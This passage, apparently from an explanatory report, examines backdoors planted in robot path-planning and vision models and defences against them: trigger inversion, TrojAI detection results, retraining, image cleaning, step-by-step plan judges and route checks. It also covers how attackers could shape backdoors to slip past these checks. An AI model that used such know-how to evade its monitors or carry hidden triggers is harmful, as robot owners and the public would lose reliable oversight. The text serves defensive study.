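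A backdoor in a shared model could also affect robots in several countries. TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will hit 5 UK cities soon* lists Los Angeles, Chicago and Helsinki among the cities where Coco's robots already work, and reports that Deliveroo planned to introduce them in London in October 2026. If all these robots used the same backdoored model, a trigger that worked in Los Angeles might also work in London, although differences in paving and light could reduce its success rate.

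The backdoor would affect each robot only when it encountered a trigger, so stopping 100 robots at once would require placing triggers in front of all 100. Discovering the backdoor might disrupt the service more than the attack itself, since the company could have to take every robot off the streets until it had a model it trusted.

Shared training data could spread a backdoor to other companies' robots. In November 2026 Serve began offering robot makers a catalogue of data from its pavement robots for training their own models, according to Korosec's *Serve Robotics launches new business to become the AWS for robots*. Serve's chief executive mentioned farms and warehouses as possible markets. There is no sign that anyone has poisoned this data. If someone did, each buyer's model would still have to learn the backdoor, and a trigger suited to pavements might never appear in a warehouse.

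### Redirecting robots without a backdoor

An attacker who can change the delivery address does not need a backdoor in a model. In August 2025 a pseudonymous security researcher found a way to do this with robots made by Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company best known for BellaBot, a cat-faced restaurant robot. Xakep, a Russian security magazine, cites an estimate that Pudu had 23% of the market for such robots.

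*I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) describes a flaw in Pudu's servers, which checked whether a user had a valid login token but not whether that user had permission to control a particular robot. Anyone with a token could therefore send any Pudu robot anywhere, change its settings or look up its past jobs. According to Xakep, an attacker could get a token by opening a test account meant for people trying the robots before buying.

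BobDaHacker warned that the flaw could let a diner have somebody else's meal brought to their table, or let an intruder divert a hospital robot carrying medicine. FlashBot, an office robot that has arms and can use lifts, might take confidential documents to a back door. BobDaHacker does not report that any criminal used the flaw.

The Pudu flaw let an outsider set the robot's destination, which a backdoor in local steering would not do. The robot could travel safely to the wrong place with its positioning, steering and obstacle avoidance all working correctly.

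BobDaHacker first wrote to Pudu on 12 August, then emailed more than 50 employees on 21 August. After getting no reply, the researcher contacted major customers, including Skylark Holdings, which has more than 7,000 restaurants in Japan. Pudu answered within 48 hours and fixed the flaw two days later. BobDaHacker originally accused the company of ignoring the reports, but corrected the post on 3 September after meeting with Pudu. The sales and support teams had not received the first emails, and the company had started work on a fix as soon as it saw the report.

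Alshammari and colleagues found weaknesses on the robot itself. They were able to read and change the code of one commercial indoor robot's Android app and then rebuild it. The app had no way to detect this tampering. A backup setting could also expose indoor maps, delivery schedules and customers' details.

The researchers link these flaws to attackers who might want to interfere with deliveries, cause collisions or steal information. However, they only changed the app's screen in an emulator, which is software that imitates an Android device, and did not redirect a real robot. To do that, an attacker would have to change the right part of the app and install the altered version on the robot.

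A flaw in a manufacturer's cloud service can affect many more robots. Alshammari and colleagues found a connection to the manufacturer's cloud service in 30% of the 40 models. The true share may be higher, because they relied on public documents and found user manuals for only 15 models.

News reports sometimes use the word "backdoor" in its older sense of hidden remote access. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that Unitree Robotics had installed an apparent backdoor on its Go1 robot dogs that let anyone spy on customers. Later that year, researchers found a Bluetooth flaw in several other Unitree robots that gave an attacker complete control. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that an infected robot could automatically infect others within Bluetooth range. A learned backdoor, by contrast,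 reaches a new robot only when somebody installs the model on it.

For most purposes, an ordinary intrusion gives an attacker more control. With the Pudu flaw, an outsider could choose a robot and a destination at any time, from any country. A learned backdoor offers only the behaviour planted in advance and needs a trigger near the robot. But an intruder needs a working connection and may leave records on a server. A learned backdoor is also harder to fix. Pudu could close its flaw by adding a permission check to its servers, but a similar patch would not remove a backdoor from a model's weights.

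## Can a backdoor be found, removed or contained?

An owner can limit the harm from a backdoor more reliably than they can find or remove it. Tests before deployment have detected many backdoored models in experiments, but the best results came from small networks or from defenders who already knew what to look for. Retraining a backdoored planner left most of the planted behaviour in place. Once the robot is driving, fairly simple checks on where it goes can catch many planted behaviours whatever the trigger is, but they sometimes stop a robot that is doing nothing wrong.

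### Retraining on clean data

The obvious repair is to keep training the planner on clean examples, which might remove the backdoor. Xiong and Jagannathan tried this on planners with the Branch behaviour, using their synthetic maps.

| Planner | How the backdoor got in | Trigger rate before (average of four behaviours) | Trigger rate after (Branch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Training loss | 98.73% | 89.10% |
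| Sampling | Poisoning | 98.01% | 85.41% |
| Search | Training loss | 96.16% | 91.33% |
| Search | Poisoning | 96.06% | 92.14% |

They put the reduction at about 10%. That fits the sampling planners, but the search planners seem to have lost only 4 or 5 percentage points. (The comparison is rough, because the "before" figures average all four behaviours.)

Ordinary performance improved slightly at the same time. Paths became 0.31 to 1.31% shorter, and the planners explored a little less before finding them. Planners with no backdoor improved in the same way because they had trained for longer. An owner who judged the repair by ordinary tests would think it had worked.

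The small classifier from Manoj and Blum's work helps explain why clean training does so little to remove a backdoor. It computes x₁ + w·x₂, where x₂ is 0 in all clean data and the attacker has raised w to 100. Training changes a weight according to how much that weight affects the output. When x₂ is 0, w has no effect on the output, so w stays at 100 however long clean training lasts. In a real planner, many of the same weights process both clean and triggered maps, so clean training probably disturbs the backdoor a little.

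Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor more when the new data differ from the old. In Zhou and colleagues' robot-arm tests, such fine-tuning weakened a backdoor spread across the whole model, but one hidden in the model's most stable parts survived.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion leaves the planner as it is and tries to reconstruct the trigger, so that the owner can reject the model. It is the attack in reverse. The attacker fixes the trigger and changes the planner's weights until triggered maps give a high score φ for the planted behaviour, whereas the defender fixes the weights and changes the trigger. The defender looks for the pattern Δ and mask m that give the highest value of

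φ(f(M′, s₀, g))

over many clean maps, where M′ is a map with the trigger drawn on it. The search goes like this:

1. Put a rough first pattern on a batch of clean maps.
2. Run the suspect planner on those maps and score each path with φ.
3. Calculate, for every pixel of Δ and m, whether a small increase or decrease would raise the score.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the better direction and go back to step 2.

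If the planner has a backdoor for φ, one mark raises the score on many maps, and the search should find that mark or a similar one. A planner without a backdoor should have no such mark, because a few pixels that divert the path on one map will do nothing on most others.

Xiong and Jagannathan measured the average pixel difference between the real trigger and the recovered one, on a scale from 0 to 255. The difference was between 4.56 and 9.19 for Misguide and Trap, the two behaviours that involve a single region. It was between 10.21 and 19.84 for Branch and Waste Energy, which involve several regions.

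These numbers are hard to interpret because they depend on the area the average covers. If the average covers only the trigger, an error of 19.84 is less than 8% of the pixel range, and the match is close. But in the formula, the trigger is an array the size of the whole map. Averaged over 64 by 64 pixels, a blank guess would have an error of only 0.56 for a white trigger three pixels wide, which is lower than every reported result.

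The pictures are better evidence. With the right formula for φ, the search produced a clear pattern. On planners with no backdoor, it produced none for any of the four behaviours, so there were no false alarms. But Xiong and Jagannathan give no numerical cut-off for a "clear" pattern, which an owner would need to automate the check.

### When the planted behaviour is unknown

The search works only if the defender knows φ. When Xiong and Jagannathan used the formula for Branch to examine a planner with the Waste Energy backdoor, they found no clear pattern.

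This is much less of a problem for image classifiers. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten possible labels, so a defender can run ten searches, one for each label the attacker might have chosen. A path planner has no such list. Suppose the defender divides a 10-by-10-metre map into 100 squares and considers every possible period within 20 steps. There are 210 such periods, so Misguide has 100 × 210 = 21,000 versions, and Trap has another 21,000. Branch uses two pairs of squares, which can be chosen in about 12 million ways, so it has about 2.6 billion versions once the periods are included.

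The defender might need far fewer searches if the search target only has to be close to the real one. Signed distance scores a path higher as it comes closer to a region, so a search aimed a metre to one side of the real target might still find the trigger. Xiong and Jagannathan compared the right formula with an entirely different one, so their comparison leaves this question open.

A defender could also search for any small mark that greatly changes the path, without specifying the kind of change. But a good planner should change its path when a mark looks like a wall across a corridor, so the defender would have to separate reasonable detours from planted ones. That again requires some idea of what the attacker wanted.

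Trigger inversion is more practical as a test for a particular danger. An owner worried about traffic could use it to check whether any small mark sends the robot into the road. This takes one formula for each stretch of road, and the owner already knows where the roads are.

### Detecting backdoors in navigation policies

A defender can measure reward instead of specifying the behaviour. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) does this for agents that learned competitive games by reinforcement learning and have a backdoor that makes them lose. The damage builds up over several steps and is hard to recognise at the first one, so the researchers wait, for example 40 steps or more, and then check the total reward. The backdoored agent's reward fell even when its opponent stood still or moved at random, so the opponent's skill could not explain the loss.

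A driving robot may not have time for 40 steps. At ten commands a second, they take 4 seconds, during which a robot moving at walking pace covers about 5.6 metres. A backdoor that barely lowers the robot's reward, such as one that causes a short detour past a chosen doorway, might not show up at all.

The largest tests of detection come from TrojAI. In each round, the evaluators trained a set of models, some clean and some backdoored, and released part of the set for research teams to develop detectors on. They kept the rest on a closed server and ran the teams' detectors there. Four of the later rounds used agents moving through a simulated space, beginning with LavaWorld, which has a single safe crossing.

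In Randomized LavaWorld, lava squares are placed at random, and the agent drives into the lava when five of them form a cross. In Colorful Memory, an agent must remember an object and find its match at the end of a corridor, but a certain pattern of wall colours makes it choose the wrong one. In the Safety Gymnasium test, the closest to a delivery robot, a wheeled agent with simulated LiDAR drives to a target while other objects wander around it. If those objects flank or follow it in a particular formation, it heads for an obstacle instead. Reese and colleagues compare this to malicious bystanders who trigger a hidden behaviour by the way they walk.

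The main measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table covers the last three of the four rounds.

| Round | Models tested | Detectors counted | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
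| Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

The averages leave out detectors that fell below a minimum standard, so they show what the better entries achieved.

Some detectors used weight analysis without running the agent. This method calculates simple statistics for each layer of the network, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. A classifier then learns from example models which values suggest a backdoor. In the first LavaWorld round, one team's version reached an AUC of 0.99 and examined all the models in about ten minutes.

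Trigger inversion also did well, with an AUC of 1.00 in both LavaWorld rounds. An agent on a grid has only a handful of moves, so a defender has few possible behaviours to consider. This may partly explain why inversion was easier there than it would be for a planner with thousands of possible target regions.

### From a contest to one robot

A delivery company would find it harder to get such results. The teams had example models to learn from, both clean and backdoored, although in some later rounds they received only one of each. A company that buys a planner usually has only that planner. If the supplier fine-tuned a public model, the company can compare the two sets of weights, and Reese and colleagues write that having a clean original makes detection significantly easier.

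Weight analysis also gets worse as networks grow, because a large network has more spare capacity across which the backdoor's changes can be spread. The navigating agents used small networks. In a round on object-detection models, weight analysis reached an AUC of only 0.75, while the best trigger-inversion entry reached 0.93. In a 2024 round on instruction-following language models, the kind many language-guided robots use, every detector scored below 0.6.

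Detection can also be good on average but fail badly on a particular model. The counts for Colorful Memory imply that 12 of the 17 detectors missed one backdoored model. In both that round and Safety Gymnasium, detectors also made more mistakes on agents that were better at their tasks, so a careful attacker may be harder to catch than these averages suggest.

False alarms are a problem when backdoors are rare. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 might catch 88% of backdoored models while flagging 12% of clean ones. If 10 models in every 1,000 have a backdoor, the detector would flag about 9 of those and about 119 clean ones, so only one in 14 flagged models would have a backdoor. A company could use such a detector to decide which models to examine more closely, but not which to throw away. Reese and colleagues report that false positives remained a problem throughout the programme.

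An attacker may also accept a less reliable trigger, because a robot that passes the same junction 50 times a day needs to react only occasionally for the attack to be worthwhile. Reese and colleagues tested detectors on language models whose backdoors worked less often than the contest required. In a question-answering round, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. In another round, some previously perfect detectors fell almost to chance. They did not run this test on navigating agents.

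### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

TrojAI scored attempts at removal with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A_before − A_after) / A_before × (C_after / C_before)

Here A is the attack success rate and C is clean performance. A perfect repair scores 1. A repair that destroys clean performance or leaves the backdoor intact scores close to 0.

Xiong and Jagannathan's retraining would score roughly 0.04 to 0.13 on this scale, if clean performance counts as unchanged. For example, the score for the sampling planner with poisoned data would be (98.01 − 85.41) / 98.01, or about 0.13.

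The best TrojAI methods did much better on image classifiers. One was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, to correct a network's internal signals while it processes an image. It scored at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for deleting suspicious weights. On language models, the best entry scored 0.52. These scores also include clean models, so they are not strictly comparable with the planners' scores.

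A method called selective amnesia trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its real task and the backdoor, then reteaches the real task with a small set of correctly labeled examples. This avoids the weakness of ordinary retraining, which does little to change the weights behind the backdoor. The method worked on images and text. Whether a path planner could relearn its task this way is unknown, because the removal rounds did not include navigating agents.

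Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, since a defender cannot be certain that nothing is left. If a company has good reason to suspect that a planner has a backdoor, replacing the planner is safer than repairing it. None of the defences so far has been tried on a physical robot.

### Cleaning the camera image

Bera, a defence from Li and colleagues' study of attention in backdoored robot models, is designed to erase the trigger from the camera image before the robot acts. It does not change the robot's model, and it has been tested on real robots.

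The owner first records successful runs with no trigger present. From about a fifth of them, Bera calculates the average features μ of the small squares that make up an image, and how much those features normally vary, Σ. For each square in a new image, with features b, it then computes

s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

and flags the square if s is above a threshold. With a single feature, s is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If the feature is normally 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 gives s = 9, which is very unusual. If the standard deviation is 6, the same value gives s = 1, which is quite ordinary.

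Bera also sorts the squares into six groups by how much attention they receive in the middle and later layers, and picks the group that receives the most. Li and colleagues chose six to match the six joints of the robot arm, though it is unclear why the number of groups should be related to the number of joints. Bera treats squares that both tests pick out as part of a trigger. A second network fills them in from the surrounding image, and the robot acts on the filled-in image.

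The table gives the results for DexGraspVLA, one of the two models they tested, with 30 trials for each task.

| Task | Attack success without Bera | Attack success with Bera | Correct action restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping a drinks can | 96.67% | 3.33% | 83.33% |
| Lifting a cube | 90.00% | 10.00% | 70.00% |
| Pulling out a tissue | 93.33% | 13.33% | 66.67% |
| Shaking hands | 93.33% | 6.67% | 76.67% |

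With the other model, OpenVLA, attack success fell from at least 90% to at most 6.67%. Clean performance never dropped by more than 3.33 percentage points, or one trial in 30. On average, DexGraspVLA did what the user wanted in 74.17% of triggered trials, what the attacker wanted in 8.33%, and neither in the remaining 17.5%. The best of the six rival defences restored the correct action in only 34.17% of triggered trials.

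The test for unusual features seems to contribute most to the system's performance. Li and colleagues combined clean performance and resistance to the attack into one score out of 100. The complete system averaged 87.5, compared with 78.8 without the attention test and 57.5 without the test for unusual features.

These experiments used arms and humanoids, and a street would be harder. The recordings pair one image, taken before the movement starts, with the whole movement that follows, but a driving robot needs a new image many times a second. Bera would have about 45 milliseconds per image to keep up with the TurtleBot3's camera, and Li and colleagues don't report how fast Bera runs.

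Streets are also full of unusual things. Bera could misclassify a fallen branch or a child in a costume as a trigger and replace it with empty pavement in the camera image. A LiDAR that works independently of the camera would still detect the obstacle, so an owner would need to keep one on the robot.

Bera was also weaker against a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene, than against a checkerboard or a round block. Attackers are likely to prefer natural-looking objects for the same reason. Bera needs access to the model's internal features and attention, so it suits a model that runs on the owner's computers better than one on a supplier's server. Because it cleans only images, it cannot stop a backdoor that reacts to the feel of the ground.

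### Checking each planned step

A robot that plans with a language model produces a readable list of actions, which a second language model can check. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *PROTEA*. Several of them had earlier planted trigger words in robots' planners.

PROTEA first removes from the description of the surroundings any objects that the plan does not involve. A language model then classifies each action in the plan, one at a time, as harmless or malicious, based on the current state of the room and the actions so far. If an action is classified as harmless, another call to a language model updates the state of the room, and the next action is checked. If an action is classified as malicious, the robot stops.

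The memory is meant to catch harm that can't be seen in any single step. In one example from the paper, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with harmless steps in between.

Altaweel and colleagues made a test set by inserting harmful actions into 750 household plans from a simulator. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

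| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.807 | 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.855 | 0.754 | 0.856 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.689 | 0.946 |

With these three judges, checking every step caused many more false alarms and caught hardly any more harmful plans. For instance, the judges flagged a robot for approaching a bin or throwing away clean towels. Three weaker judges missed between 21% and 49% of the harmful plans when they read the whole plan at once, and caught considerably more when they checked every step. All six judges are now old models, and current ones would probably raise fewer false alarms.

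The method may not transfer well to driving. The judges had the most trouble recognising the loss of important items, such as a phone or keys thrown in the bin, where each action looks normal and only the object makes it wrong. A detour is similar, because "turn left at the junction" looks harmless to a judge that doesn't know the customer lives to the right. A learned path planner also returns positions instead of sentences, and ordinary geometric calculations can check those faster than a language model can.

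Altaweel and colleagues inserted the harmful actions themselves, so the test did not involve a backdoored planner. They also had a real robot throw away a container of medicine, which showed that a robot could carry out one of the harmful plans but did not measure how often PROTEA would stop it. The approach depends on a judge that the owner can trust, and a judge built on the same compromised model as the planner might share its backdoor.

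### Independent checks on the route

A planned path is easy to check without knowing anything about backdoors. Xiong and Jagannathan's attack does not train the planner to reach the owner's goal when the trigger is present, so many of the triggered paths should fail a check that the path ends at the goal. The robot can also compare the path's length with that of a path from a conventional planner. If the conventional path is 10 metres long and the learned one is 16, the robot can take the conventional path and report the difference.

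Three other safeguards act on the robot's movement. A LiDAR collision stop brakes when something is too close. An area limit stops the robot if it drives somewhere it is not allowed. A progress alarm calls a remote operator if the robot has not come closer to its goal within a set time.

The table shows what each should catch. It follows from the definitions of the planted behaviours, not from experiments.

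| Planted behaviour | Comparison with a conventional route | LiDAR collision stop | Area limit | Progress alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong destination | Yes | No | Only if it is outside the area | Yes, once the robot stops getting closer |
| Trapped in a region | Yes | No | No | Yes, after a delay |
| Circling | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the loop lasts long enough |
| Sudden stop | No, the robot is still on its route | No | No | Yes, but it may look like ordinary waiting |
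| Driving into an obstacle | Only if the robot leaves its route first | Usually | No | Only after the crash |

The collision stop does not prevent the first three behaviours, because Xiong and Jagannathan trained their planners to avoid obstacles while misbehaving. It can also fail to prevent the last one, since a backdoored TurtleBot3 hit an obstacle with its collision avoidance switched on. Comparing routes covers the first three behaviours, but it would classify a robot that has stopped on its route as waiting for a gap in the crowd.

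The checks add little protection if they rely on the same compromised software. If a backdoored vision model marks a clear passage as blocked, a conventional planner that uses the same map will also route the robot around it. An independent check needs its own sensor, or at least its own software for reading the sensor.

Checking also takes time. A robot at walking pace would travel about 3.7 metres in the time that BIT*, the conventional planner in Qureshi and colleagues' tests, needed to find a path. The owner could let the robot start while the check runs, or use a rougher and faster conventional planner, since the aim is only to spot a large detour.

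Ordinary delays would set off many progress alarms. If a company makes 1,000 deliveries a day and 5% of them include a harmless wait longer than the alarm's time limit, operators receive 50 false alarms a day. They might see no real attack for years, and they would soon learn to dismiss the alarm. A longer limit causes fewer false alarms but gives a thief more time with a trapped robot.

### How an attacker could respond

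Many of these defences rely on a pattern that known attacks happen to share, and an attacker who has read about a defence can avoid the pattern. Reese and colleagues describe a cycle in which new attacks easily break such defences, and they call for methods with mathematical guarantees. One candidate is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise during training so that a small change to the input has less effect, but they report no test of it on a navigating agent.

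The route check has a different weakness in that an attacker can design the backdoor to pass it. Xiong and Jagannathan's language already lets the attacker require that the path end at the goal and not be much longer than normal. The planner would then learn detours that meet both conditions.

Even so, the check limits what those detours can do. Suppose the goal is 10 metres away across open ground and the owner accepts paths up to 10% longer than the shortest. An 11-metre path can pass only through points whose distances from the start and the goal add up to 11 metres or less. Those points form an ellipse, and halfway along it the robot can be at most

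√(5.5² − 5²) ≈ 2.3 metres

to the side. The attacker can no longer send the robot to the far side of a square. On a narrow pavement, though, 2.3 metres could still put it in the road, so the owner would need an area limit as well.

This bound applies to each planned path separately. If the robot plans a new path every few seconds and each is 10% too long in a slightly different direction, the detours can add up, so the owner should also compare the whole journey with the robot's original route. Unlike Bera, these checks do not depend on what the trigger is. They work equally well against a printed patch, a patch of rough ground or a position on the map, provided that the robot's estimate of its own position is correct.
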